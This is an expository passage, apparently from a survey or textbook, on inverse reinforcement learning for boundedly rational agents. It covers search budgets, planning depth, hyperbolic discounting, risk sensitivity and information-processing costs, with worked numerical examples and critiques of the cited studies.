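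Adding more free parameters to the standard model may not help either. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with a related limitation. The driver pays more attention to some kinds of obstacle than to others. The researchers generated 100 of its journeys and fitted an extra reward, a discount rate, a rate of purely random choice and $\beta$ together. Even the best fit did not capture how the driver behaved. They chose the scenario to show that this failure can happen, so the result is not evidence of how common it is.

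### Inferring the budget along with the reward

Jacob and colleagues treat the amount of search as one more unknown. In their latent inference budget model, several agents may share a reward function $R_\theta$, but each agent $i$ has its own distribution $p(k \mid \eta_i)$ over budgets. At every step the agent draws a budget $k$, runs its search for $k$ steps and acts on the result. The analyst sees the action but not the budget, and so adds up the probability of the action under every possible budget. The fitted $\theta$ and $\eta$ are the ones that maximise

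$$\sum_i \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \log \sum_k p(k \mid \eta_i)\, \pi(a \mid s; R_\theta, k)$$

where $D_i$ is the record of agent $i$'s choices. Jacob and colleagues can also include a prior on the parameters.

An agent at the fork might look three steps ahead 80% of the time and five steps ahead the rest of the time. It then takes the near reward with probability $0.8 \times 0.953 + 0.2 \times 0.001$, or about 76%. An agent that always looks three steps ahead but values the near reward at only 1.16 takes it equally often. The analyst can't separate the budget from the reward using one fork, and so needs forks with different layouts. If the reward of 10 is eight steps away, where neither agent can see it, the first agent takes the near reward 95% of the time and the second still takes it 76% of the time.

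Jacob and colleagues compute the sum over budgets from a single run of the agent's search. They assume that the agent uses an anytime algorithm, meaning one that can stop at any point and still give an answer. Such an algorithm produces a series of intermediate results $f_1, f_2, \dots$, each of which is enough to choose an action. It computes each result from the one before with a small, fixed amount of computation. A run of 20 steps therefore also produces the results for every smaller budget, so the whole sum takes 20 steps, while separate runs would take $1 + 2 + \dots + 20 = 210$.

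The model is tested on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. An agent estimates the value of a position from the rewards at the exits and the position's distance from them, ignoring the walls. It searches $k$ moves ahead, where $k$ is its budget, for the position with the highest estimate, and is more likely to choose a move that leads to a better position. The five agents have budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The analyst knows the form of this estimate but has to infer the rewards and budgets.

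The budget model predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new positions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model with a fitted $\beta$. Models that assumed the same budget for every agent did worse, predicting 5% with a budget of 0 and 16% with a budget of 20. The budget model also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly. The fitted values of $\beta$ did not differ significantly between the agents, so they could not be used to distinguish an agent that looks one move ahead from one that looks twenty moves ahead.

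However, Jacob and colleagues generated these data from the same model that they then fitted. They acknowledge this and describe the maze as a check that the method works under ideal conditions. Because the model recovered the budgets so well, they suggest that its wrong predictions come entirely from errors in the inferred rewards. This probably overstates those errors, since the agents choose partly at random and no model could predict every move. Jacob and colleagues report no direct measure of how close the inferred rewards came to the true ones, so even under ideal conditions the results provide little evidence about how well the method infers goals.

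Jacob and colleagues also tested the model on people. In one dataset, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out, and the analyst has to infer which colour the speaker meant. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other person will understand or choose the words. When they fitted a separate budget distribution for each level of player skill, the model inferred the right colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version and 83.3% for a model that took the words literally. When they grouped the games by difficulty instead, the budget model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann one. The inferred budgets were more informative, because they identified the weakest players as purely literal speakers. But allowing for limited reasoning barely helped to infer what people meant, and it only slightly improved predictions of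 human chess moves, where the goal is known.

### Agents that plan a little, act and plan again

The maze agents start a new search at every move. People more often make part of a plan, carry it out and then plan further. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) builds this pattern into the observation model.

Their agent draws a budget at random, this time a number of states to examine. It then searches with a noisy version of A\*, a standard algorithm that always examines next the state with the lowest estimated total cost, meaning the cost of reaching that state plus a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. When the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget, it adopts the plan that leads to the last state it picked. It follows that plan and searches again only when the plan runs out or something unexpected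 happens. With their usual settings, the budget averages 38 states, in puzzles with around 100,000 states.

A single bad search can therefore produce a long run of bad actions. Because the Boltzmann model treats errors as independent, an analyst who uses it will look for a goal that makes the whole run sensible. If the agent's plans are $p_1, \dots, p_t$ and the analyst can see the states and actions clearly, the probability of a goal $g$ is

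$$P(g \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(g) \sum_{p_{1:t}} \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(p_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_{\tau-1}, g)\, P(a_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_\tau)$$

There are too many possible plans to add up, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate the sum with an algorithm they call sequential inverse plan search. It starts with a set of guesses, for example ten for each goal, and each guess includes a partial plan. When the agent moves, the algorithm gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. If a guess has no plan for the next step, the algorithm simulates another limited search to extend it. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, the algorithm can drop low-weight guesses, copy high-weight ones and replace some with new goals or plans. The total weight of the guesses for a goal is the current estimate of that goal's probability. Because the agent plans as it goes, the analyst never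 has to compute a complete plan for every goal in advance.

One of the test puzzles is a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that each open one door. In one episode the agent picks up a key, then turns back and picks up a second. The algorithm at first rates the yellow gem as the most likely goal, but when the agent turns back it switches to the blue one, which needs both keys. A Boltzmann model continues to rate the yellow gem as most likely, because it treats the walk back as random slips. Eight people watched ten such episodes, and their judgments correlated much more strongly with those of plan search ($r = 0.89$) than with those of the Boltzmann model ($r = 0.51$).

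Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured accuracy on simulated agents in four tasks. They compared plan search with two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, both of which compute a Boltzmann policy for every goal. One version samples states at random as it computes the policies. The other is given the states the agents will visit, which an analyst watching in real time could not know. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each method ranked the true goal first, after a quarter of the episode and after three quarters.

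| Task | Plan search | Boltzmann, random states | Boltzmann, states known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 53, 67 | 33, 92 | 42, 86 |
| Keys and gems (3 goals) | 74, 74 | 33, 33 | 44, 80 |
| Spelling with blocks (5 goals) | 78, 91 | 42, 56 | 73, 96 |
| Attacks on servers (20 goals) | 65, 87 | 5, 5 | 94, 100 |

On two of the tasks, the version that samples at random does no better than guessing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that its computation mostly fails to converge in large state spaces, so its low scores reflect the difficulty of computing a full policy more than the Boltzmann assumption. The version that knows the states in advance overtakes plan search by the third quarter in every task. Plan search usually identifies the goal earlier, however, and it is much faster than the version that samples at random. In the gem maze, it took 0.86 seconds per step on average,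 compared with 154.

As in the maze study, many of these episodes came from the same agent model that the algorithm assumes. When the simulated agents used a cruder heuristic than the algorithm assumed, its accuracy in the spelling task fell from 87% to 43%, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of this drop to those agents' erratic behavior. In the gem maze, the goals of agents with a better heuristic than assumed were easier to infer, and accuracy rose from 73% to 90%. The algorithm also worked fairly well on five real people, with 79% accuracy in the gem maze and 73% in the spelling task. This is some of the more useful evidence here because it compares real people's inferred goals with their true goals. But the sample is very small, and the published results don't include a Boltzmann model's score on the same people.

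*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends the agent so that it can also slip while carrying out a plan or briefly confuse its goal with a similar one. The paper then examines plans that fail irreversibly. In one episode, the agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors, but it uses its only key on the first door without collecting the other two keys and gets stuck. Both people and the extended model inferred that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the door. The Boltzmann model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. An agent that plans fully would not lock itself out of reaching the gem it wants, so under that model the mistake counts as evidence that it wants a different one.

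Across 16 episodes in each of two tasks, the extended model's estimates correlated with people's average judgments at 0.87 and 0.86, higher than for the Boltzmann model or for versions that left out one kind of mistake. But in the spelling task, the Boltzmann model also matched people well when the agent planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues think this is because the agent only had to undo one or two actions, which look much like random slips. Modelling search helps the analyst most when a bad plan runs for many steps or can't be undone.

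In all of these tests, the analyst starts with a short list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points out that the computation needed to simulate the agents' plans grows with the product of the number of goals, the search budget and the number of steps. The paper tries to avoid a fixed list by using the agent's actions so far to propose goals. For example, if the agent puts an *i* on an *n*, the algorithm proposes that the agent may be spelling "pink" and checks that guess against the next moves.

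### How far ahead people look

Whether these models suit people depends on how people search. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied this with a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Because the goal is known, the researchers only have to model how players pursue it.

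The model scores a position by a weighted count of patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap. It then builds a tree of continuations, repeatedly extending the line of play that scores best for both sides and discarding moves that score poorly. Before each move it drops some patterns at random, to represent lapses of attention. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the weights, the size of the tree, the threshold for discarding moves, the noise and the rate of lapses separately for each player.

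The model predicted 40.8% of the moves it hadn't been fitted to in games between 40 people who played without a time limit, far more than a random choice among the empty squares would match. It was also checked against evidence other than choices. It predicted how long people took over their moves (average correlation 0.35), and in a separate experiment with ten people, the squares its search visited resembled the ones they looked at (0.54). Such evidence matters because an analyst who sees only choices might mistake a better heuristic for a deeper search. Van Opheusden and colleagues report that their fits don't confuse the two, at least for the patterns the model includes.

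Van Opheusden and colleagues measure depth as the length of the best line of play in the tree, and they estimate that most players search 4 to 6 moves deep. When 30 people played over five sessions, their depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session and their lapses became rarer. In another experiment, people planned more deeply when they had 20 seconds per move than when they had 5. But van Opheusden and colleagues warn against taking the estimate of 4 to 6 moves literally. It is higher than players report and higher than earlier studies found. The model's noise adds up along each line of play, so it plans the later moves only loosely. The model also often keeps searching after its decision has settled. A version that stops sooner gives lower depths, and we can't tell from choices alone when people stop searching.

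People who are new to a game seem to search much less. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play mostly unfamiliar games on a grid, each game only once. The games differed in board size, the number of pieces a player needed in a row, and other rules. One model looked a single step ahead and scored each move by how far it advanced the player's own rows and blocked the opponent's. Another, based on van Opheusden and colleagues' work, searched about five steps ahead with a more elaborate heuristic. Over 9,892 moves, the one-step model gave people's actual moves about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper model did. It fit better in 37 of 41 games. The exceptions were tic-tac-toe, which most people already know, and some unusual games, such as those in which completing a row loses. Towards the end of a game,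 when fewer moves remain to consider, deeper models did about as well.

These two models differ in both depth and heuristic, so the comparison of moves doesn't isolate depth. In a separate experiment, people judged who was likely to win before anyone had played, and there a deeper search did make the model fit worse. Experience probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, but in van Opheusden and colleagues' experiment, five sessions of practice added only about one move to search depth. The rest may come from how each model defines depth and what it assumes about the heuristic. An estimate that someone looks five moves ahead is therefore hard to carry over from one model to another.

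Search depth also changes with the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first plans with those of simulated planners, on problems that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. For each group of problems, people's plans most often matched those of the planner that searched exactly as deep as the problems required. At the fork, an agent that usually looks three steps ahead might look five steps ahead if it suspected that three weren't enough. An analyst who had measured its depth on easy problems could then assume that it had missed a distant reward when it had seen the reward and rejected it.

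Kim and colleagues let the depth vary from moment to moment. They start from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward by training a policy to behave so much like people that a classifier can't tell them apart. In their version, several policies share one reward. Each adds up the reward over its own number of steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything after that. Once these policies are trained, a further network learns how likely each depth $h$ is in each state:

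$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\, \pi^h(a \mid s)$$

This has the same form as Jacob and colleagues' sum over budgets, but the weights depend on the situation instead of on the agent.

Kim and colleagues tested the new method on 52 people who guided a simulated pedestrian across a road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. In new episodes, it correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in the pedestrian task, against 54.9% for the standard method, and 71.8% in the driving task, against 62.9%. The inferred search depths correlated with some of the participants' own reports of anxiety and impulsiveness, but nobody directly measured how far ahead they looked. The two methods inferred consistent rewards, so in these tasks allowing for limited search improved predictions of people's actions without much changing the estimate of what they wanted.

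## Short horizons and inconsistent discounting

An agent that can't see a distant reward may behave just like one that sees it and doesn't care. Researchers call both of them myopic, and the word covers at least four kinds of agent. Three of them value a reward $r$ that arrives after $t$ steps at $w(t)\,r$ and differ only in the weight $w$:

- With a low discount factor, $w(t) = \gamma^t$ and $\gamma$ is well below 1. Each step of delay takes away the same proportion of the value.
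- With a cut-off horizon, $w(t) = 1$ for the next $n$ steps and 0 after that.
- With hyperbolic discounting, $w(t) = 1/(1+kt)$ for some positive $k$. The weight falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

The remaining kind of agent searches only a few steps ahead and relies on a rough estimate of the value of later steps. It may value the distant reward as much as a patient agent does.

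### A preference that reverses

A hyperbolic discounter with $k = 1$ that is offered 6 now or 10 after two steps takes the 6, because the 10 is worth only $10/3 = 3.33$ to it. If both rewards are five steps further away, the 6 is worth $6/6 = 1.0$ and the 10 is worth $10/8 = 1.25$, so the agent prefers the 10. If it can still change its choice later, it will switch to the 6 once that reward is less than two steps away.

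An exponential discounter never does this. Delaying both rewards by five steps multiplies both values by $\gamma^5$, so at either distance the agent prefers the 6 if $\gamma$ is below about 0.77 and the 10 if it is above. An agent with a cut-off horizon can reverse its preference, but only in the opposite direction to a hyperbolic discounter, whatever the value of $n$. If $n = 5$, it takes the 10 when both rewards are close, but prefers the 6 when they are further away, because the 10 is then beyond its horizon.

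An agent with a shallow search could show any of these patterns, depending on its estimate. To identify it, the analyst has to keep the rewards and delays fixed and change what the agent can work out, for example by pointing out the later reward or allowing more time to think. This doesn't affect the other three agents, because they already know about the reward.

| Agent | Delay both rewards equally | Enlarge the later reward | Point out the later reward |
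|---|---|---|---|
| Low discount factor | Preference never reverses | Switches to it eventually | No effect |
| Cut-off horizon | Can switch from larger to smaller | No effect beyond the horizon | No effect |
| Shallow search | Depends on the estimate | No effect unless the estimate reflects it | Can switch to it |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Can switch from smaller to larger | Switches to it eventually | No effect |

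Noise makes the reversal harder to see. A hyperbolic agent that follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ takes the 6 in 94% of cases when it is available now and in 44% when it is five steps away. For an exponential agent with $\gamma = 0.7$, the figures are 75% and 55%. The analyst would need to observe about a hundred of the distant choices to tell 44% from 55% with much confidence.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces a preference reversal. Adding the same delay to two rewards leaves the preference between them unchanged only if the ratio of their weights stays the same, and only $\gamma^t$ keeps every such ratio constant. In the hyperbolic example, the ratio rises from 1/3 to 3/4, and the agent's preference switches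 when the ratio passes 0.6. People show such reversals in experiments, which is one reason many behavioural scientists prefer the hyperbolic curve.

### Agents that foresee the reversal and agents that don't

A hyperbolic discounter's behavior depends on both its discount curve and whether it expects its preferences to change. A naive agent assumes that it will keep ranking its options as it does now, while a sophisticated agent predicts how its preferences will change and plans around this.

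Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a gym example. Buying a membership has a reward of $-1$, exercising at the next step has $-16$, and enjoying the benefits one step later has $+30$. The agent can also go home, for a reward of $0$, at the start or after buying the membership. With $k = 1$, the full plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$. The naive agent therefore buys a membership and goes home without using it. The sophisticated agent foresees this and goes home at once. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute agent, which sticks to its original preferences and so buys the membership and exercises.

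If an analyst assumes exponential discounting, no choice of $\gamma$ explains the naive agent's behaviour unless buying a membership is itself rewarding. The sophisticated agent's behaviour is easier to explain, but the natural explanation, that the agent has no interest in getting fit, is wrong.

Even an analyst who knows $k$ and knows that the agent is naive can't work out from this behaviour what the agent wants. If the rewards were instead $+1$ for buying, $-1$ for exercising and 0 for the benefits, exercising would still be worth $-1$ to the agent once it had the membership, and buying would still be worth 1 at the start. A naive agent with Boltzmann noise would therefore behave identically under both sets of rewards. But by any patient standard, exercising would make an agent with the original rewards better off, while one with the new rewards just likes having a membership.

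Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment whose episodes all end within a fixed number of steps, provided that $w(1)$ differs from $\gamma$. In these environments, any reward function has a counterpart that leads to the same behaviour in the biased agent but to a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with $\gamma$. As with false beliefs about dynamics, the proof relies on rewards that can vary freely with states and actions. Evidence from another situation can distinguish the two reward functions. If the agent could make a binding booking for a gym session seven steps ahead, the session would be worth $-16/8 + 30/9 = 1.33$ under the original rewards and $-1/8$ under the new ones.

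### Doughnuts on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues built both kinds of agent into their observation model. At delay $t$, an agent values an action at

$$EU_t(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a)}{1+kt} + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\bigl[EU_{t+1}(s',a')\bigr]$$

and expects to follow the Boltzmann model on these values, with choice probabilities $C_t(a \mid s)$. The naive agent predicts its next action $a'$ from $C_{t+1}$, so it carries today's discounting forward. The sophisticated agent predicts it from $C_0$. Both make their actual choices with $t = 0$, which means that only the sophisticated agent predicts its own behaviour correctly.

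The agents walk around a small grid that contains a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting in the moment but a poor choice overall. The shortest route to the café passes the more distant doughnut shop. The naive agent sets out for the café along this route but gives in and eats at the doughnut shop. If it had wanted doughnuts all along, it would have gone to the nearer branch. The sophisticated agent takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

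Suppose a doughnut shop worth 6 is five steps down the road and a café is two steps beyond it. With $k = 1$ and no noise, a naive agent sets out for the café only if the café is worth more than 8, and gives in at the shop only if the café is worth less than 18. A café worth 10 meets both conditions. An agent that sets out for the café and then stops for a doughnut must therefore prefer the café. With $k = 0.1$, the same behavior puts the café's value between 6.8 and 7.2, and with $k = 0$ no value fits, so the analyst has to infer the preference and the discounting together.

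For a sophisticated agent with $k = 1$ and a café worth 10, an eight-step detour is worth $10/9 = 1.11$, which is more than the 1.0 it gets from a doughnut. A ten-step detour is worth only 0.91, so the agent heads straight for the doughnuts and looks just like an agent that likes doughnuts best. Evans and colleagues' sophisticated agent behaves the same way when it has no safe route and knows it would give in.

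Starting with uniform priors, the algorithm infers from the naive agent's walk that the agent is either very noisy or naive. If it is naive, it must value the café somewhat more than the doughnuts, but not much more. The sophisticated agent's walk gives a similar trade-off between the value of the café and $k$, because an agent that valued the café highly enough could have walked past the shop without stopping for doughnuts.

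In another test, the agent eats at the doughnut chain in two episodes and at the café in one. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, and this rises if high noise has a low prior probability. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. The 120 people who rated temptation highest had already watched the agent go to the café in two episodes, so they had good reason to think it preferred the café. Without seeing those episodes, 31 people wrote explanations of the naive walk and 40 of the sophisticated one. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than time inconsistency. For example, some thought the agent didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation accounts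 for the walks only within a narrow range of rewards.

The three-episode comparison is weaker than it sounds. Of 50 people, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but their 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points includes an even split. If each person gave a single either-or answer, the usual interval would be about twice as wide. The result suggests that people don't simply count visits, which would favour doughnuts, but we would expect the same result if they were guessing. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgment for evaluating these algorithms.

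### Aversion to risk

Researchers have also added attitudes to risk to the observation model by hand. The standard model assumes that an agent goes by the average outcome, but many people give extra weight to bad ones. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, represent this with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions. The agent evaluates an uncertain cost $Z$ by its average under the worst distribution in the set:

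$$\rho(Z) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[Z]$$

The agent is risk-neutral if $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the true distribution, and considers only the worst case if $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) gives conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, as a leading example of such a measure.

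Suppose an agent knows that it has a 5% chance of falling on an icy path and that it would lose 20 units of reward if it fell. Its average loss is 1. If it judges the path by the average loss in only the worst tenth of outcomes, it counts a loss of 10, because half of those outcomes are falls. An analyst who assumes that it averages over all outcomes will conclude that it minds a fall ten times as much as it does. The agent also acts exactly like one that averages over all outcomes but falsely believes it will fall half the time.

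Changing which color wins can distinguish a false belief from an aversion to uncertainty. In the Ellsberg paradox, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer the first urn when offered \$10 for drawing a red ball, and they still prefer it when offered \$10 for a black ball instead. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, but a set $\mathcal{P}$ of several possible mixtures does.

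Majumdar and colleagues tested their method on ten people playing a driving game. Each player had to follow another car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds, the leading car chose one of five manoeuvres at random, with only a 2.5% chance of slowing sharply. Some players dropped back just before each change, while others stayed close throughout. Nothing is uncertain between the leader's choices, so the algorithm first infers each player's costs from how they react during those periods. It then uses how they prepare for the next change to rule out every distribution over manoeuvres under which that preparation would not make sense.

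With one minute of data per player, the method predicted the distance to the leader more accurately than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten players, by about 30% in the best case. For one player, its error was twice as large as the risk-neutral model's, because it inferred that they feared nearly every possible distribution. Averaged over all ten players, the two models' errors were almost the same, at 5.9 and 6.0. Singh and colleagues later extended the method to agents that plan several manoeuvres in a row. They report a clear improvement over the risk-neutral model in a more realistic simulator, again with ten people, especially when a collision was possible. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) applies a related method to a grid world and to a model of ride-sharing passengers facing price changes. The driving studies measure how well the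 models predict actions, and nobody independently checked whether the inferred costs matched what the drivers cared about.

### One bias at a time

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, object that such methods each account for specific human shortcomings but neglect the general problem of an agent whose rationality is unknown. People can be impatient, misinformed and afraid of risk at once, and a model that includes only one of these biases will attribute the effects of the others to it.

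The most cautious player in the driving game is probably an example. This player dropped back further than the risk-sensitive model predicted. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that this player may have overestimated how much the leader would slow down, because the player had rarely seen it happen. With a 2.5% chance at each change, nearly half the players would not have seen it once in their minute of practice. The model assumes players know how large each change of speed is, so it would fit such a mistake as risk aversion. It also assumes they look ahead to only one change of speed.

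The obvious remedy is to put several biases in one model, as Evans and colleagues did with false beliefs and time inconsistency. *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, a companion paper from 2015, adds two kinds of myopic agent, agents that plan by simulating random futures, and a case of procrastination, all within the same framework (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a project summary for the Future of Life Institute). The 2015 paper also shows that an analyst who assumes optimal behaviour can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. This could happen with a cut-off horizon, since the agent will pass up a reward of any size that lies beyond it. But each added bias also gives the analyst another way to explain the same walk, so a richer model needs more varied evidence.

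Defenders of simpler models can reply that even a partial account of an agent's bias may be better than treating all its errors as noise. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* offers a test on simulated agents. Its agents have an impulsive system 1 with reward $r_1$ and a deliberate system 2 with reward $r_2$. For a single choice, the agent maximises

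$$r_2(a) - \psi\,\bigl[r_1(a^*) - r_1(a)\bigr]$$

where $a^*$ is the action that system 1 would choose and $\psi$ is the cost of resisting it. Say that system 1 gives a doughnut 1 and a kale smoothie 0, while system 2 gives them $-1$ and 1. The agent then eats the doughnut if $\psi$ is above 2. If system 1 discounts the future more steeply than system 2, resisting is cheaper when the snack is for tomorrow. An agent with $\psi$ somewhat above 2 will therefore choose a doughnut for today and kale for tomorrow. This is a preference reversal without any hyperbolic discounting, so a reversal alone doesn't reveal which bias caused it.

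The experiment used 50 simulated walks from every starting square of a grid with a doughnut and a smoothie. A standard model with random noise inferred that the agents liked doughnuts, even when given the true discount rates and plenty of data, because agents that started near the doughnut ate it. Models that included the agents' actual bias correctly inferred that only system 1 liked doughnuts.

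The two versions of the agent differ in whether system 1 foresees that system 2 will later overrule it. When the researchers fitted the version with foresight to agents without it, the model still ranked the rewards correctly. When they fitted the version without foresight to agents with it, the model got the goals wrong, as the standard model had.

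## Errors as the price of processing information

The agent with two systems incurs a penalty for resisting its impulses. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, propose that every agent incurs a penalty for departing from what it would do without thinking. Their example is an antelope that has spotted a predator. The predator would probably catch it before it had compared every escape route, so it does better to settle quickly for a reasonable direction. On this view, the agent makes errors because it stops deliberating once the penalty for further thought would outweigh the benefit.

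### The default policy

What the agent would do without thinking is its default policy, $\pi_0$. Thinking turns this into the policy $\pi$ that the analyst observes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the agent has moved:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same. If the default splits evenly between A and B, choosing A 80% of the time gives a divergence of 0.19, and always choosing A gives 0.69. If the default picks A only 10% of the time, always choosing A gives 2.30.

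Let $U(a)$ be the utility of an action, which for a single choice is just its reward. The agent picks the policy that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

To find this policy, define $\pi^*(a) = \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}/Z$, where $Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the utility gives $U(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\bigl[\ln(\pi^*(a)/\pi_0(a)) + \ln Z\bigr]$. If we substitute this into the objective, $\pi_0$ cancels and leaves

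$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical policies, so the agent does best with $\pi = \pi^*$:

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\, e^{\beta U(a)}$$

When $\beta$ is near zero, the penalty for thinking outweighs the benefit, so the agent follows its default. As $\beta$ grows, the agent gets closer to always choosing the best action, as long as the default gives that action some chance. If the default never takes an action, the agent never takes it either, however good it is, so its absence from the record is no evidence of its value.

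With a uniform default, $\pi_0$ cancels and the formula becomes the Boltzmann model, as *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) also points out. A good fit is only weak evidence that limits on processing information cause the agent's errors, because the hidden tastes in Rawat and Rust's derivation produce the same probabilities.

Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm in the cost from three assumptions about narrowing down a set of options: the cost depends only on the prior probability $p$ of the options that remain, it rises as $p$ falls, and narrowing in two stages costs the same as narrowing in one. The only cost that satisfies all three is $-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln p$. Picking one of eight equally likely options, for example, costs three times as much as picking one of two. The first assumption is the doubtful one because it ignores how hard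 the best option is to find, which mattered in the maze with two stars.

An agent that weighed these costs would face a harder problem than one that just looked for the best action. Ortega and Braun avoid this regress by supposing that the agent samples options at random, keeps the best so far, and stops when its resources run out. The number of samples then determines $\beta$. But their equations imply that this agent's $U$ is not its reward. If $F(v)$ is the share of options worth no more than $v$, an agent that takes the best of $m$ samples from a continuous range follows the formula with $\beta = m-1$ and $U = \ln F(v)$. An analyst who fits the formula will recover how an option ranks among the alternatives, so the top option gets the same $U$ whether it is slightly better than the rest or a hundred times better.

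### Habit or desire

For two actions, the formula gives

$$U(A) - U(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} - \ln\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\right]$$

Suppose an agent picks A 80% of the time and $\beta = 1$. The first logarithm is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If the default is uniform, the second logarithm is zero and A is worth 1.39 more than B. With a default of 80/20, the two logarithms cancel, so the agent has no preference. With a default of 90/10, the second logarithm is $\ln 9$, or 2.20, and B is worth 0.81 more than A, even though the agent chooses A four times as often as B.

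The agent in the last case has good reason to choose B only 20% of the time. Always choosing B would incur a processing penalty of 2.30, much more than the reward it could gain. Raising B's share from 10% to 20% adds 0.08 in reward and 0.04 in penalty, and any further increase would add more penalty than reward.

Habit and desire are therefore confounded unless the analyst knows the default. Watching the same choice for longer doesn't help. Neither does paying the agent a known amount to choose B, because each unit paid lowers the log odds of A by $\beta$ whatever the default is. This reveals $\beta$ but not the habit. The three explanations do make different predictions if thinking becomes cheaper or more expensive:

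| Default (A/B) | Value of A minus value of B | A's share if $\beta$ doubles | A's share if $\beta$ falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.39 | 94% | 50% |
| 80/20 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 90/10 | −0.81 | 64% | 90% |

An analyst could try to vary $\beta$ by giving the agent more or less time. This works only if time affects nothing but $\beta$. If a rushed agent also falls back on a different habit, the default in the last column is wrong.

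### Costs at every step

When the agent makes several decisions in a row, it pays at each one, and the costs still to come affect what it does now. Working backwards from the end, with a discount factor added to Ortega and Braun's version, the solution is

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta\,[Q(s,a) - V(s)]}$$

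Ortega and Braun also let $\beta$ differ from one decision to the next. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) interprets $V$ as the guaranteed reward the agent would accept instead of facing the decisions ahead, given their information costs.

Suppose an agent can go to a junction where one turning is worth 2 and the other 0. An optimal agent values the junction at 2. With $\beta = 1$, an agent with a uniform default values it at 1.43, and one whose default takes the bad turning 90% of the time values it at only 0.49. This last agent would prefer a guaranteed reward of 1 to the junction. Like the sophisticated agent that walks around the doughnut shop, it avoids a decision that it expects to handle badly. An analyst who ignores the information processing that the later decision requires will conclude that the agent doesn't much want the reward of 2.

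Over several steps, using a uniform default differs slightly from giving the agent a bonus for varied choices, which is the usual way to derive the Boltzmann model in machine learning. The bonus version adds $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln n$ to the value of any state with $n$ actions, so the agent favours states with many options even if they all lead to the same result. The two versions produce the same behaviour if every state offers the same number of actions and the agent can't change how long the episode lasts.

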